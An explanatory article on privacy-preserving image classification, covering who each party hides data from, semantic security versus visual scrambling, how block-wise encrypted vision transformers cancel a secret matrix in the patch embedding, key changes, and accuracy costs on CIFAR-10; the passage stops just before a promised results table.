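# Privacy-preserving image classification with encrypted inputs and models: what is protected and from whom

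## Who are the parties, and what does each want to hide from whom?

Privacy-preserving image classification lets someone get an image labelled by a model on another party's computer without showing that party the image. An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and simple non-linear steps. Training on a large collection of labelled images sets the multipliers, called weights. Training is expensive, so many organisations send their images to somebody else's model.

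*Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the cryptographic methods, explains that the customer has to upload data that may be sensitive because the company considers its weights its property and will not send them to the customer. There would be no technical problem if the customer were willing to reveal the data or the company were willing to share the weights.

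For example, a hospital may want a second reading of its chest X-rays from a diagnostics company that has trained a model to do this well. The company has no data centre, so it runs the model on machines rented from a cloud firm. The hospital would rather not show its patients' X-rays to the cloud firm, and perhaps not to the company either. The company would rather not share its model with anyone.

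### Four roles, and how they merge

The hospital is the client, and the X-ray it submits is the query image. The diagnostics company is the model owner. The cloud firm is the provider, whose machines run the computation. Everyone else is an outsider, such as someone tapping the network, a burglar with a stolen disk, or a rival company.

Much of the literature has fewer roles than this, and it matters which ones a paper has merged. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a chest X-ray service as its example, but the company runs its own server. The owner and provider are then one party, "the server", and the hospital has to hide its X-rays from the people who built the model. Most cryptographic work uses this two-party setup.

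Work on scrambled images tends to treat the model owner, the provider and the client as separate parties. *Block-Wise Encryption for Reliable Vision Transformer models* (Kiya, Iijima and Nagamori, 2023) assumes a trusted model owner and an untrusted provider. The owner trains the model on ordinary images, encrypts the finished model with a secret key, gives the encrypted model to the provider and sends the key to the client. The client scrambles each query image with that key before submitting it. The provider never holds the key, but the owner does, and anyone with the key can undo the scrambling. So the hospital's films stay hidden from the cloud firm only as long as the diagnostics company does not share the key with it, and the company can unscramble any films the cloud firm forwards.

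That worry doesn't arise when the client also owns the model, as when a hospital group trains its own model and only rents the computers. The group then has to protect its data and model only from the provider and outsiders. There can also be several model owners. *Federated Inference* (2026) deals with predictions that draw on several companies' models, where the client's input must stay confidential.

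### What each party might want

The query image is the obvious thing to protect. The provider, its staff and anyone who breaks into its machines are best placed to see it. The model owner may also want the image, since a steady supply of new X-rays is useful for training the next model.

The predicted label can also be sensitive, though this is easier to overlook. A provider that cannot make out an X-ray but can read the label "pneumonia" still learns the likely diagnosis. Methods called "privacy-preserving" differ in whether they hide the label from the provider. Wei and colleagues require that the server learn neither the input nor the output. In the arrangement of Kiya and colleagues, the provider runs the encrypted model on the encrypted image and sends back the result, which it can read.

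The training images belong to people who take no part in the transaction. Anyone who can query the model, whether client, provider or outsider, may try a membership inference attack, which *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) defines as working out whether a specific record was in the training set. If the model was trained on the patients of one specialist clinic, confirming that someone's image was in the training set is enough to reveal something about their health.

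The model's owner wants to hide its weights from the provider, which stores the file, and from competitors, who may sign up as clients. Kiya and colleagues argue that owners should treat a trained model as intellectual property because producing one takes image collection, labelling, computing time and expertise. Keeping the file secret does not prevent model extraction, in which a client sends many queries, records the answers and trains a copy on them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary queries may be enough to replicate any prediction service, and they aim only to avoid making the copying easier.

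Finally, the owner wants to control who can use the model, which is not always the same as controlling who has the weights. A thief could copy the weight file from the cloud but get useless answers from it without a key. A client who has extracted a copy can use something close to the model without ever seeing the file.

### Why ordinary encryption stops short

The hospital presumably encrypts its traffic already, and the cloud provider can store the X-ray on an encrypted disk. These measures work well against someone who taps the connection or steals the disk, but they don't hide the X-ray from the provider. The model has to multiply pixel values by weights, and it can't do this on ordinarily encrypted data because the encrypted numbers have no usable relation to the pixel values. The provider must therefore decrypt the X-ray to produce a diagnosis, and its machine then holds the unencrypted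 image.

*Beyond Classification* (Ranke, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) sorts privacy-preserving methods by what they change. Some carry out the ordinary computation in protected form. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on ciphertexts it cannot read, joint protocols have the client and server compute together, and trusted hardware runs the computation in a sealed region of the processor. Other methods change the image. Block-wise encryption, for example, scrambles it in a way that a suitable model can still process.

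Ranke and colleagues put federated learning and differential privacy, two better-known techniques, in a separate group that alters training. Federated learning lets several hospitals train a joint model while each keeps its own records, but Kiya and colleagues point out that it does not cover query images. Differential privacy in training usually means adding calibrated noise. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), it quantifies the risk to people whose information appears in a dataset, but a patient whose X-ray arrives after training is not in that dataset. *Inference Privacy* (2024) extends the idea to queries by perturbing the input or the output, and reports that stronger privacy often makes the answers less useful.

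### What an attacker does, and what an attacker knows

A security claim is meaningful only if it specifies whom the scheme protects against and how that party is assumed to behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but then studies all the data it saw. A malicious party may also deviate from the protocol. Zeng and colleagues call the malicious model more realistic, but report that most cryptographic work on private inference assumes semi-honest parties, mainly because the protocols are faster. Several of the exceptions they list are secure against at most one malicious party.

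Under the semi-honest assumption, the hospital trusts the cloud firm to run the right software but not to refrain from looking at the data. This is believable for a large company with a reputation to protect and some curious employees, but not for a provider that intruders have taken over. The assumption also leaves out harm unrelated to secrecy, since a malicious provider could run a cheaper model and return wrong diagnoses. Clients can misbehave too, but Wei and colleagues do not require their system to withstand malformed ciphertexts or queries that no real image could have produced.

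The other half is knowledge. Cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows the method in full and lacks only the key. Beyond that:

- A ciphertext-only attacker has the encrypted images and nothing else. In the running case this is a cloud firm with a disk full of scrambled X-rays. Such an attacker still knows roughly what a chest looks like.
- A known-plaintext attacker also has some originals together with their encrypted versions. A patient might post a film online, or the hospital might publish one as a teaching case.
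- A chosen-plaintext attacker can get images of their own choice encrypted under the hospital's key, perhaps through an employee, or by bringing in films from elsewhere and asking for a reading.

In public-key encryption, anyone can use the public key to encrypt plaintexts of their choice, so a scheme that can't withstand chosen-plaintext attacks is useless. Kiya and colleagues make a narrower claim, about an attacker who knows the method but not the key, has only encrypted images, and wants to restore their visual content. This attacker is the weakest of the three. It may be a fair model of a cloud provider that never sees an original image, but a hospital would have trouble guaranteeing that because many of its films are in circulation.

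### Semantic security, and the handkerchief

The usual yardstick for encryption goes back to Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*. Their idea was to protect every fact about a message, in addition to the message as a whole. Let $P$ be any yes-or-no property that is easy to compute from the message $m$, and let $p \geq 1/2$ be the probability of the likelier answer before anyone has seen a ciphertext. An attacker can always be right with probability $p$ by guessing that answer. The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker who sees the ciphertext can guess $P(m)$ correctly with probability above

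$$p + \varepsilon$$

for any $\varepsilon$ that is large enough to matter.

Suppose one in ten of the hospital's films shows pneumonia. Someone who has seen none of them can guess "no pneumonia" every time and be right 90% of the time. Under a semantically secure scheme, having the encrypted films improves that accuracy by at most a negligible amount. The same is true for guessing the patient's sex, whether the patient has a pacemaker, or the picture's average brightness.

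Textbooks now usually define semantic security through a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them and has to say which it is. The scheme is semantically secure if every feasible attacker does only negligibly better than guessing at random. This is a strict standard, because a scheme fails even if all an attacker can do is tell an encrypted chest X-ray from an encrypted photograph of a horse with the same dimensions. A ciphertext may reveal only the length of the message, which for uncompressed images means little more than their size in pixels.

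This standard requires randomness if one key is used for many messages. If a scheme always turns the same film into the same ciphertext, an observer can see when the hospital sends the same film twice. Goldwasser and Micali therefore randomized encryption, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts, all of which decrypt to the original. The scheme of Kiya and colleagues has no such randomness, so each image has exactly one encrypted form under a given key.

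A scheme that lets the provider read the predicted label cannot be semantically secure against that provider, however well it scrambles the image. For example, whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia is a property of the image. A provider that runs the model it was given on the scrambled X-ray and reads the answer has computed that property from the ciphertext. Semantic security therefore requires the label to be encrypted too.

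Image scrambling schemes usually have a different goal. Kiya and colleagues require that nobody without the key be able to reconstruct "perceptual information", meaning what a person would see in the picture. Long before anyone applied this sort of goal to neural networks, Goldwasser and Micali compared it to covering your face with a handkerchief. The handkerchief helps hide who you are, but your mother and close friends will still recognise you, and strangers can still see your height and hair colour. Similarly, a scrambled X-ray may look like static to a radiologist but still let a program detect that it matches last month's film or came from a particular machine.

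The mother and the close friends illustrate how a function that is hard to reverse on random numbers may be easy to reverse on inputs of a special form. Goldwasser and Micali noted that real messages nearly always have some structure. Images have a lot of structure, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other and chest X-rays resemble other chest X-rays.

A large number of possible keys does not make a cipher secure. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet, and the space, for another symbol has about $10^{28}$ keys, yet newspaper readers solve such ciphers as puzzles because the swap preserves the pattern of repeated letters. Papers on image encryption often report statistics such as how similar the scrambled picture is to the original or how evenly its pixel values are spread. Ranke and colleagues treat these as indicators of how strongly a method alters the visible image, and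 say they do not by themselves establish resistance to reconstruction, recognition or inference of someone's attributes. They also use the word "encryption" for any transformation that the key can reverse, whether or not it is secure. That is a sensible way to read the phrase "learnable encryption" in general.

The weaker goal is still useful, though it differs from the protection most people expect from the word "encryption". It keeps a technician from casually browsing patients' films, and some hospitals may find it worthwhile if it barely affects accuracy or speed.

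### The classifier and the test images

Much of the recent work on scrambled images uses one type of classifier, the vision transformer or ViT, because of how an image enters it. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the transformer, a network designed for sequences of words, and fed it pieces of pictures. The model cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives $N = 224^2/16^2 = 196$ patches, and each patch, written out as a row, holds $16 \times 16 \times 3 = 768$ numbers. What goes into the transformer is

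$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x^1E;\ x^2E;\ \dots;\ x^NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

where $x^i$ is the $i$-th patch. The matrix $E$, the patch embedding, turns each patch into a vector, and the model applies the same $E$ to all of them. $E_{\text{pos}}$, the position embedding, adds a different learned vector at each place in the sequence, so that the model can tell the top left corner from the middle. The class token $x_{\text{class}}$ is one extra learned vector that belongs to no patch. Its final state, after all the layers, is what the model uses to choose a label.

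The model does not use the pixels directly after this line. In a convolutional network, the older standard design, every layer is built around the closeness of neighbouring pixels. A ViT's attention layers instead compare every patch with every other patch, near or far, and its position embeddings start with no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn the layout from data. A ViT can therefore be made to accept scrambled patches by adjusting only $E$ and $E_{\text{pos}}$.

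Learning the layout takes a lot of data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a ViT trained on a mid-sized collection scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks, but matched or beat the best of them after training on 14 million to 300 million images. People usually take a model already trained on a huge public collection and fine-tune it, which means briefly continuing its training on the task at hand. That collection is often ImageNet, a name used for two datasets. According to *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021), the full set has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes, while ImageNet-1K, which is what "ImageNet" means in most papers, is a selection of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes.

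The field relies largely on a small dataset, CIFAR-10, for testing. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ship, deer and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in a hundred classes. Ranke and colleagues list the datasets used for five image-scrambling schemes. All five used CIFAR-10, one also used a subset of ImageNet, and none used medical images.

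CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than chest X-rays, which often have more than two thousand pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 is also nearly solved for a good ViT. One of the large models of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, pre-trained on the full ImageNet, reached 99.15% on CIFAR-10 and 85.30% on ImageNet-1K, so a method that somewhat harms classification could easily show no loss on CIFAR-10. Kiya and colleagues enlarge the CIFAR images from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels before scrambling them in blocks of 16 by 16. Each block therefore covers only a little over two original pixels in each direction and has very little detail to hide or lose.

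Whatever the method, a hospital in this position would want answers to the following.

| Question | What an answer might look like |
|---|---|
| Who runs the computation, and does that party own the model? | The owner; a separate provider; partly the client |
| Who creates the keys, and who else holds them? | The client alone; the owner and the client; a hardware maker |
| Who can learn anything about the query image? | Named parties, and what each can learn |
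| Who can read the predicted label? | The client alone; also the provider or the owner |
| Who can read the weights? | Named parties, and which parts of the model |
| Can someone with a stolen copy use the model? | Yes; only with a key; only at reduced accuracy |
| What may the attacker know? | Ciphertexts only; known pairs; chosen images |
| How may the attacker behave? | Semi-honest; malicious; several parties acting together |
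| What supports the security claim? | A proof and its assumptions; attacks that failed; image statistics |
| How much accuracy does the method cost? | The loss against the same model on plain images, and the dataset |
| How much time and data traffic does one image take? | Seconds and megabytes, on stated hardware |

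## How can a model classify an image scrambled block by block?

Block-wise scrambling began as a way to send private photos through social networks. To send a picture securely, people normally compress it and then encrypt the result. That fails on a photo-sharing site, because the company recompresses uploads and needs an actual picture to do so. "Encryption-then-compression" reverses the order. The sender scrambles the picture with a secret key and uploads it as an ordinary image file, the company compresses it, and a friend with the key unscrambles it. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022) traces learnable encryption back to these schemes.

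JPEG compression relies on neighbouring pixels resembling each other, so the scrambling has to leave small square blocks of the picture mostly intact. A standard cipher would make the image look like noise, which JPEG can't compress. *Grayscale-based Block Scrambling Image Encryption for Social Networking Services* (2018) puts the smallest usable block for colour pictures at 16 by 16 pixels. Smaller blocks interfere with the way JPEG stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness.

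### The basic operations

Later schemes use the same few operations. The definitions below are close to those of Ranke and colleagues. The example is a 2-by-2 block of grey values, with 10 and 20 in the top row and 30 and 40 in the bottom row.

| Operation | What it does | The example block afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Block permutation | Moves whole blocks to other places in the picture | Unchanged, but somewhere else |
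| Rotation and flipping | Turns a block by quarter turns and mirrors it, giving 8 orientations | 30, 10 / 40, 20 |
| Pixel shuffling | Reorders the values inside a block | 40, 20 / 10, 30 |
| Negative-positive inversion | Replaces a value $v$ with $255 - v$, like a photographic negative | 245, 235 / 225, 215 |
| Colour shuffling | Swaps the red, green and blue values, giving 6 orders | No effect on grey; a pixel (200, 50, 10) might become (50, 200, 10) |

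The photo-sharing scheme uses all of these except pixel shuffling. The sender randomly chooses an orientation, an inversion and a colour order separately for each block, so each block has $8 \times 2 \times 6 = 96$ possible versions, not counting changes in its position. A 1024-by-768 picture has 3,072 blocks.

Block permutation moves the blocks around but leaves their contents intact, so each block still shows a bit of the picture, such as sky or skin. Pixel shuffling scrambles the detail inside each block without moving the block itself, so a coarse version of the scene may still be visible. Most schemes therefore combine operations that rearrange blocks with operations that change their contents. All of these operations are reversible with the key and discard no information, but it is difficult to get a classifier to use that information while the image is scrambled.

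### From photo sharing to neural networks

Some older classifiers can handle scrambled images without difficulty. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, labels an image by finding the closest training images, so it needs only the distances between images. The squared distance between the two-pixel images (3, 1) and (5, 2) is $4 + 1 = 5$, and it stays 5 if the same key swaps the pixels in both. Inverting the pixel values also preserves the distance, because $255 - 3$ and $255 - 5$ are as far apart as 3 and 5. The overview by Kiya and colleagues extends the argument to support vector machines, another older method, and reports a test on 2,432 face photographs of 38 people in which scrambling did not change the error rates.

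Scrambled images are harder for convolutional networks, because their small filters rely on neighbouring pixels staying together. Tanaka (2018), in *Learnable Image Encryption*, addressed this problem and gave the field its name. The application was security camera footage, which its holder often can't give to the developer training the network because the people filmed haven't agreed to let a developer watch them. Tanaka wanted to encrypt images so that people could not make them out but a network could still learn from them without decryption.

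The scheme cuts a colour image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. It splits every 8-bit value into its upper and lower four bits, so that 200, which is $12 \times 16 + 8$, becomes 12 and 8. Each block then holds $4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 = 96$ four-bit numbers. The scheme inverts the numbers at secretly chosen positions, shuffles all 96 and reassembles them into pixels, so the 12 may end up joined to the lower half of another value. It uses the same key for every block, so every block is inverted and shuffled in the same way.

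Tanaka handled block-wise scrambling by putting an adaptation layer in front of an ordinary network. Its filters are the same size as a block and move one whole block at a time, so they never straddle two blocks. Every block is scrambled the same way, so one set of weights can serve them all. A few more layers restore the original resolution, and any image network can follow. The adaptation layer is essentially the patch embedding of a vision transformer, two years before the ViT appeared. The scrambling has to suit the network, though. When Tanaka tried a chaotic image cipher for comparison, the network classified under half of CIFAR-10 correctly, while accuracy with the new scheme came close to accuracy on plain images.

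The fixed grid of blocks made it hard to add altered copies of scrambled images during training. Trainers routinely enlarge a dataset with shifted and mirrored copies of each image, and having the cloud make the copies saves a lot of uploading. But when the cloud shifts a scrambled image by a pixel or two, the adaptation layer's squares cover parts of two different blocks, and accuracy drops sharply. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks with Pixel-based Image Encryption* (Sirichotedumrong, Maekawa and colleagues, 2019) avoids blocks. Its method randomly inverts or keeps each of a pixel's three colour values and optionally reorders the colours, which gives $2^3 \times 6 = 48$ possible patterns per pixel. The pixels stay where they are, which helps the network but also leaves the picture's outlines in their original places.

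Madono, Tanaka and colleagues (2020) instead scrambled images more heavily in *Block-wise Scrambled Image Recognition Using Adaptation Network*. They kept Tanaka's operations inside each block, but gave every block its own key and also shuffled the blocks. For a 32-by-32 image with 64 blocks, this raises the number of keys from $96! \cdot 2^{96}$ to $(96! \cdot 2^{96})^{64} \cdot 64!$. They offer this count as their security evaluation, which is weak evidence for the reasons already given, and they concede that their images are "not exactly encrypted".

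One set of weights no longer fits all the blocks, so Madono and colleagues gave each of the 64 its own small network, followed by a matrix that learns to approximate the reverse of the block shuffle. Both are learned from labelled examples, without the key. The computation grows with the number of blocks, and Nagamori, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *Efficient Fine-Tuning with Domain Adaptation for Privacy-Preserving Vision Transformer*, consider the approach too heavy for large images. Madono and colleagues also acknowledge that whoever hosts the adaptation network can study it to learn how the scrambling works.

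### The encrypted vision transformer

All these networks have to learn to handle the scrambling. In *Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer*, Kiya, Iijima and colleagues (2022) noticed that a model owner who has the key can skip this by training a ViT on plain images and then calculating how its first step must change to accept scrambled ones.

The first version used block permutation, pixel shuffling and inversion. The calculation needs each operation on a block's values to be a matrix multiplication. Inversion meets this requirement if the model rescales pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range $-1$ to 1, as many models do. Before rescaling, inversion turns $v$ into $1 - v$, which isn't a matrix multiplication because it contains a constant. After rescaling, $v$ becomes $2v - 1$ and $1 - v$ becomes $-(2v - 1)$, so inversion only changes the sign.

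In 2023, Kiya and colleagues replaced these operations with a general matrix. As before, a 224-by-224 colour image gives $N = 196$ patches, each with $L = 768$ values.

1. The owner trains a ViT on plain images in the ordinary way.
2. The owner draws a random invertible $L \times L$ matrix $E_a$ and replaces the patch embedding $E$ with $\hat{E} = E_a E$.
3. The owner draws a random reordering of the $N$ patches, writes it as a matrix $E_b$, and replaces the position embedding with $\hat{E}_{\text{pos}} = E_b E_{\text{pos}}$. An extra first row and column in $E_b$ keep the class token in first place.
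4. The provider gets the model with these two changes. All the other weights stay as they were. The client gets the key, from which it can produce $E_a$ and $E_b$.
5. The client cuts the query image into $N$ blocks and reorders them by $E_b$. It then writes each block out as a row of $L$ numbers, multiplies the row by $E_a^{-1}$, and puts the blocks back together to send.

The provider now runs the model as if nothing had happened. Let $\bar{x}^i$ be whichever original block the reordering put in place $i$. The provider receives $\bar{x}^i E_a^{-1}$ and multiplies it by the changed patch embedding:

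$$(\bar{x}^i E_a^{-1})(E_a E) = \bar{x}^i E$$

The two matrices cancel, and what comes out is the vector that the plain model would have computed for that block.

A tiny case makes this concrete. Suppose a patch has only two values, $x = (3, 1)$, and the patch embedding turns them into a single number using the column $E = (2, 5)$. The plain model computes $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 5 = 11$. Now take

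$$E_a = \begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad E_a^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The client multiplies $x$ by $E_a^{-1}$ and sends

$$(3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8,\; -3 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6) = (2.6, -1.8).$$

The owner has already multiplied $E$ by $E_a$, so the encrypted embedding is the column

$$(0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 5,\; -0.8 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 5) = (5.2, 1.4).$$

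The provider computes $2.6 \times 5.2 + (-1.8) \times 1.4 = 13.52 - 2.52 = 11$, the right answer, without having received the pixel values 3 and 1 or the original weights 2 and 5.

It does have the 11, however. From this step on, the provider's machine holds the same numbers as if it had run the plain model on the plain image, but in a different order. It lacks the original $E$, which connects those numbers to pixels. Kiya and colleagues assume that the owner keeps both the unencrypted model and the key secret.

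The scheme adds very little work. The provider does the same number of multiplications as it would without scrambling. For a 224-by-224 image, the client multiplies 196 rows by a 768-by-768 matrix, which takes about 116 million multiplications. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second.

### Why the order of the patches does not matter

The order is the one thing that hasn't cancelled. Take three patches, and let $E_b$ swap the second and third. Writing $e^i$ for the position vector of place $i$, the transformer's input changes as follows:

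| Slot | Plain image, plain model | Scrambled image, encrypted model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x_{\text{class}} + e^0$ | $x_{\text{class}} + e^0$ |
| 1 | $x^1E + e^1$ | $x^1E + e^1$ |
| 2 | $x^2E + e^2$ | $x^3E + e^3$ |
| 3 | $x^3E + e^3$ | $x^2E + e^2$ |

The new input, $\tilde{z}_0 = E_b z_0$, has the same rows as before, with two of them swapped. Each patch still has its own position vector because the owner reordered the position embedding in step 3. Without that step, the third patch would have received the second patch's position vector, and the model would have processed a jumbled picture.

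A ViT can ignore this swap, even though the layout of a picture matters, because it gets its information about layout only from the position vectors, and these are now part of the rows themselves. Similarly, if someone drops a stack of numbered pages, the text is still readable whatever order the pages end up in, because the numbers are on the pages.

Inside the transformer, the attention step computes a new vector for each row by taking a weighted sum over all the rows. Each weight depends on the contents of the two rows it connects and on how that pair compares with the others, and never on the slots they occupy. A sum is the same whatever order its terms come in. The remaining layers process each row separately. So if the rows go in shuffled, the same results come out, shuffled in the same way. Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*,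 prove this as a theorem. For any reordering $P$ of the rows $Z$,

$$\text{Enc}(PZ) = P\,\text{Enc}(Z)$$

where Enc is the whole stack of layers. The label depends only on the final state of the class token, which $E_b$ left in first place. The encrypted model therefore gives the same answer as the original, apart from rounding errors.

Xu and colleagues note that their theorem fails for operations that slide a window across their input, such as convolutions. This matters for ConvMixer, a classifier that starts with a patch embedding like a ViT's but then uses convolutions. *A Privacy Preserving Method with a Random Orthogonal Matrix for ConvMixer Models* (2023) applies the same cancellation to ConvMixer. ConvMixer has no position embedding to reorder, so the blocks must stay in place, and only the matrix that scrambles each block hides the image. The paper concludes that ConvMixer needs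 stronger encryption inside the blocks than a ViT does.

### Which matrix to use

Any invertible matrix will cancel, so the choice of $E_a$ affects how the scrambled image looks but not the answer. A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a block by it rearranges the values without changing them, which is pixel shuffling. A dark block stays dark, and anyone can still compute its average brightness.

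A random orthogonal matrix generally has no zeros, so it blends all 768 values of a block into each new value, as the tiny example blends 3 and 1 into 2.6. The owner makes one by filling a matrix with random numbers from a secret seed and applying Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes the rows perpendicular and of length 1. Kiya and colleagues prefer random orthogonal matrices for hiding more of the picture, and also claim that they resist attacks better. The inverse of any orthogonal matrix, including a permutation matrix, is its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns exchanged), so anyone with the key can decrypt the image with little computation.

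An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and distances. For example, it can turn (3, 1) into (2.6, $-1.8$), and both have a squared length of 10. Identical blocks also remain identical under any matrix, orthogonal or not, because the client multiplies every block by the same one. All the plain black squares in the margin of a chest X-ray therefore still look alike after scrambling.

Blending produces fractional and sometimes negative values, which don't fit in an ordinary 8-bit image file without rounding. Lossy compression after scrambling also spoils the exact cancellation, even though the technique grew out of a way to make encrypted images survive JPEG.

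### Why blocks and patches must be the same size

The patch embedding processes one patch at a time, so it can undo scrambling within a patch but not across patches. If the client scrambled in blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and the model used patches of 16 by 16, each patch would contain values from four original patches, and no change to $E$ could undo the mixing.

Smaller blocks cause a different problem. If the client moved blocks of 8 by 8 pixels around the picture, one patch could end up containing quarters of four different patches, and no position vector would be right for it. The block grid must also line up with the patch grid, so a shift of even one pixel breaks the scheme. The client has to do any resizing before scrambling, because resizing blends neighbouring pixels.

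Scrambling can be finer than a patch as long as every pixel stays in its patch. In *Privacy-Preserving Image Classification Using Vision Transformer*, Qi, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022) move whole 16-by-16 blocks but shuffle pixels only within 8-by-8 quarters of each block.

All patches also have to share one $E_a$, because the ViT applies the same $E$ to all of them. This is a step back from the extended scheme of Madono and colleagues, in which each block had its own key, and an even bigger step back from photo sharing. In their overview, Kiya and colleagues advise using a different key for every picture to defend against known-plaintext attacks. A photo sender can easily do this, but here every query image has to match the one key in the model.

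### Two arrangements that look alike

Papers on encrypted ViTs describe two services, though they use much the same scrambling and often the same test images. In one, the owner trains on plain images and encrypts the finished model, as described above. In the other, the provider trains the model on images that someone else has already scrambled.

| | Encrypting a finished model | Training on encrypted images |
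|---|---|---|
| Who trains the model | The owner, on plain images | The provider, on scrambled images |
| Who holds the key | The owner and the clients | Whoever scrambles the training images, and the clients |
| Who sees plain training images | The owner | Whoever supplies them, but not the provider |
| Who sees the training labels | The owner | The supplier and the provider |
| Who sees the plain query image | The client; also the owner, if it obtains the scrambled version | The client; also any other key holder who obtains the scrambled version |
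| Who sees the predicted label | The client and the provider | The client and the provider |

The first arrangement suits the diagnostics company if it has its own secure place to train the model and the hospital accepts that the company holds the key.

The second arrangement suits a hospital group that has the images but not the computers to train a model. In the version Qi and colleagues describe, one user scrambles the training images, sends them with their labels to the provider, and later submits query images scrambled with the same key. No outside company has the key, but the provider receives each training image's diagnosis.

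The second arrangement can also have more than one key holder. In *Privacy-Preserving Vision Transformer Using Images Encrypted with Restricted Random Permutation Matrices* (Horio, Nishikawa and Kiya, 2024), a model creator scrambles the training images and a separate client scrambles the queries, both with the same key. The client is as exposed to the model creator as it would be to the owner in the first arrangement. So although the provider has no key in any of these papers, a hospital would still need to find out who does.

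The scrambling cancels exactly only in the first arrangement. When the provider trains on scrambled images, nobody has multiplied $E_a$ into the model. Qi and colleagues rely on training to do the equivalent, arguing that the patch embedding is a learnable matrix and can adapt to shuffled pixels. This usually works only approximately and lowers accuracy somewhat. Horio and colleagues reduce the drop in accuracy by scrambling less, leaving a chosen number of blocks and pixels in their original places.

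Comparisons between papers can easily be misleading when the models were trained on different kinds of images. Kiya and colleagues, for example, compare their encrypted ViT, which was trained on plain images, with Tanaka's scheme and the pixel-based one. Those two schemes train networks on scrambled images, which is a harder task.

Nagamori and colleagues combine the arrangements. A model creator takes a ViT already trained on a large collection of plain images, adjusts its two embeddings to the key as in steps 2 and 3, and uploads it. The provider then fine-tunes it on scrambled images. The model fits these images from the start, so fine-tuning doesn't have to adapt it to the scrambling. The model also keeps this fit as it trains. Nagamori and colleagues use permutation matrices, and when a key only reorders a layer's inputs, the training updates to the layer's weights are reordered in the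 same way. Xu and colleagues prove that reordering the patches leaves the updates inside the transformer unchanged. Training on scrambled images therefore proceeds nearly as it would on plain ones. The provider still sees the training labels, and the creator and the users all hold the key.

### Changing the key

A key may need to be replaced because it has leaked or because someone who knows it has left the staff. In the first arrangement, this is easy and requires no retraining. The owner goes back to the unencrypted model, draws a new $E_a$ and $E_b$, recomputes the two embeddings and sends them to the provider. The rest of the model stays the same. However, every client needs the new key at the same moment, because images scrambled with the old key no longer match the model.

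The owner could also give each client its own key and its own copy of the encrypted embeddings. If all clients share one key instead, any hospital on the service that obtained another's films could unscramble them. Kiya and colleagues mention independent keys for individual users as a benefit of easy updating.

In the second arrangement, the training images are scrambled with the key, so changing the key means scrambling the whole training set again, uploading it and retraining the model. Kiya and colleagues count this among the main drawbacks of earlier schemes. In both arrangements, a new key does not protect images the provider has already received. If the old key leaks, anyone who kept those images can read them.

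### Beyond a single label

The same approach now extends to tasks with more detailed answers. *A Privacy-Preserving Semantic-Segmentation Method Using Domain-Adaptation Technique* (Sueyoshi, Nishikawa and Kiya, 2025) applies it to segmentation, which labels every pixel, and *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation without Key Management* (Hirose, Imaizumi and Kiya, 2026) does so with a separate key for each image. *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (Sueyoshi, Nishikawa and Kiya, 2026) covers object detection by encrypting only the patch embedding and leaving the blocks in place. Instead of a single label, the provider in these tasks computes a map of the scene or a set of boxes showing what is where.

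## How much accuracy does block-wise encryption cost?

In principle, block-wise encryption does not reduce accuracy when the owner encrypts an already trained model. When a model is trained on scrambled images, the loss ranges from almost nothing to more than half of the accuracy. Published comparisons often involve networks of very different strength.

### The 2023 comparison

Kiya and colleagues compared their encrypted ViT with three older schemes on CIFAR-10: Tanaka's scheme, the pixel-based scheme, and the GAN-based scheme, which uses a neural network to disguise the images. They fine-tuned a ViT on CIFAR-10 after it had been pre-trained on the full ImageNet, which has 14 million images. For the older schemes, they trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data.

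| Network | Scheme | Plain images | Encrypted images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Encrypted finished model | 99.03% | 99.03% | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Tanaka | 91.55% | 87.02% | 4.53 |
| ResNet-20 | Pixel-based | 91.55% | 86.66% | 4.89 |
| ResNet-20 | GAN-based | 91.55% | 82.55% | 9.00 |

The encrypted ViT is 12 points more accurate than ResNet-20 under Tanaka's scheme, but about 7.5 of those points separate the two networks even without encryption, because the ViT was trained on millions of extra images. The other 4.5 points are accuracy lost to Tanaka's scrambling, which raises ResNet-20's error rate by about half, from 8.45% to 12.98%.

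The accuracy a scheme loses also depends on the network. Nagamori and colleagues list results for the older schemes on several networks, including the kind of pre-trained ViT they use themselves. Each cell below gives accuracy on plain images, then on encrypted ones. ShakeDrop here means a stronger convolutional network than ResNet-20, with the scheme's own adaptation layers in front.

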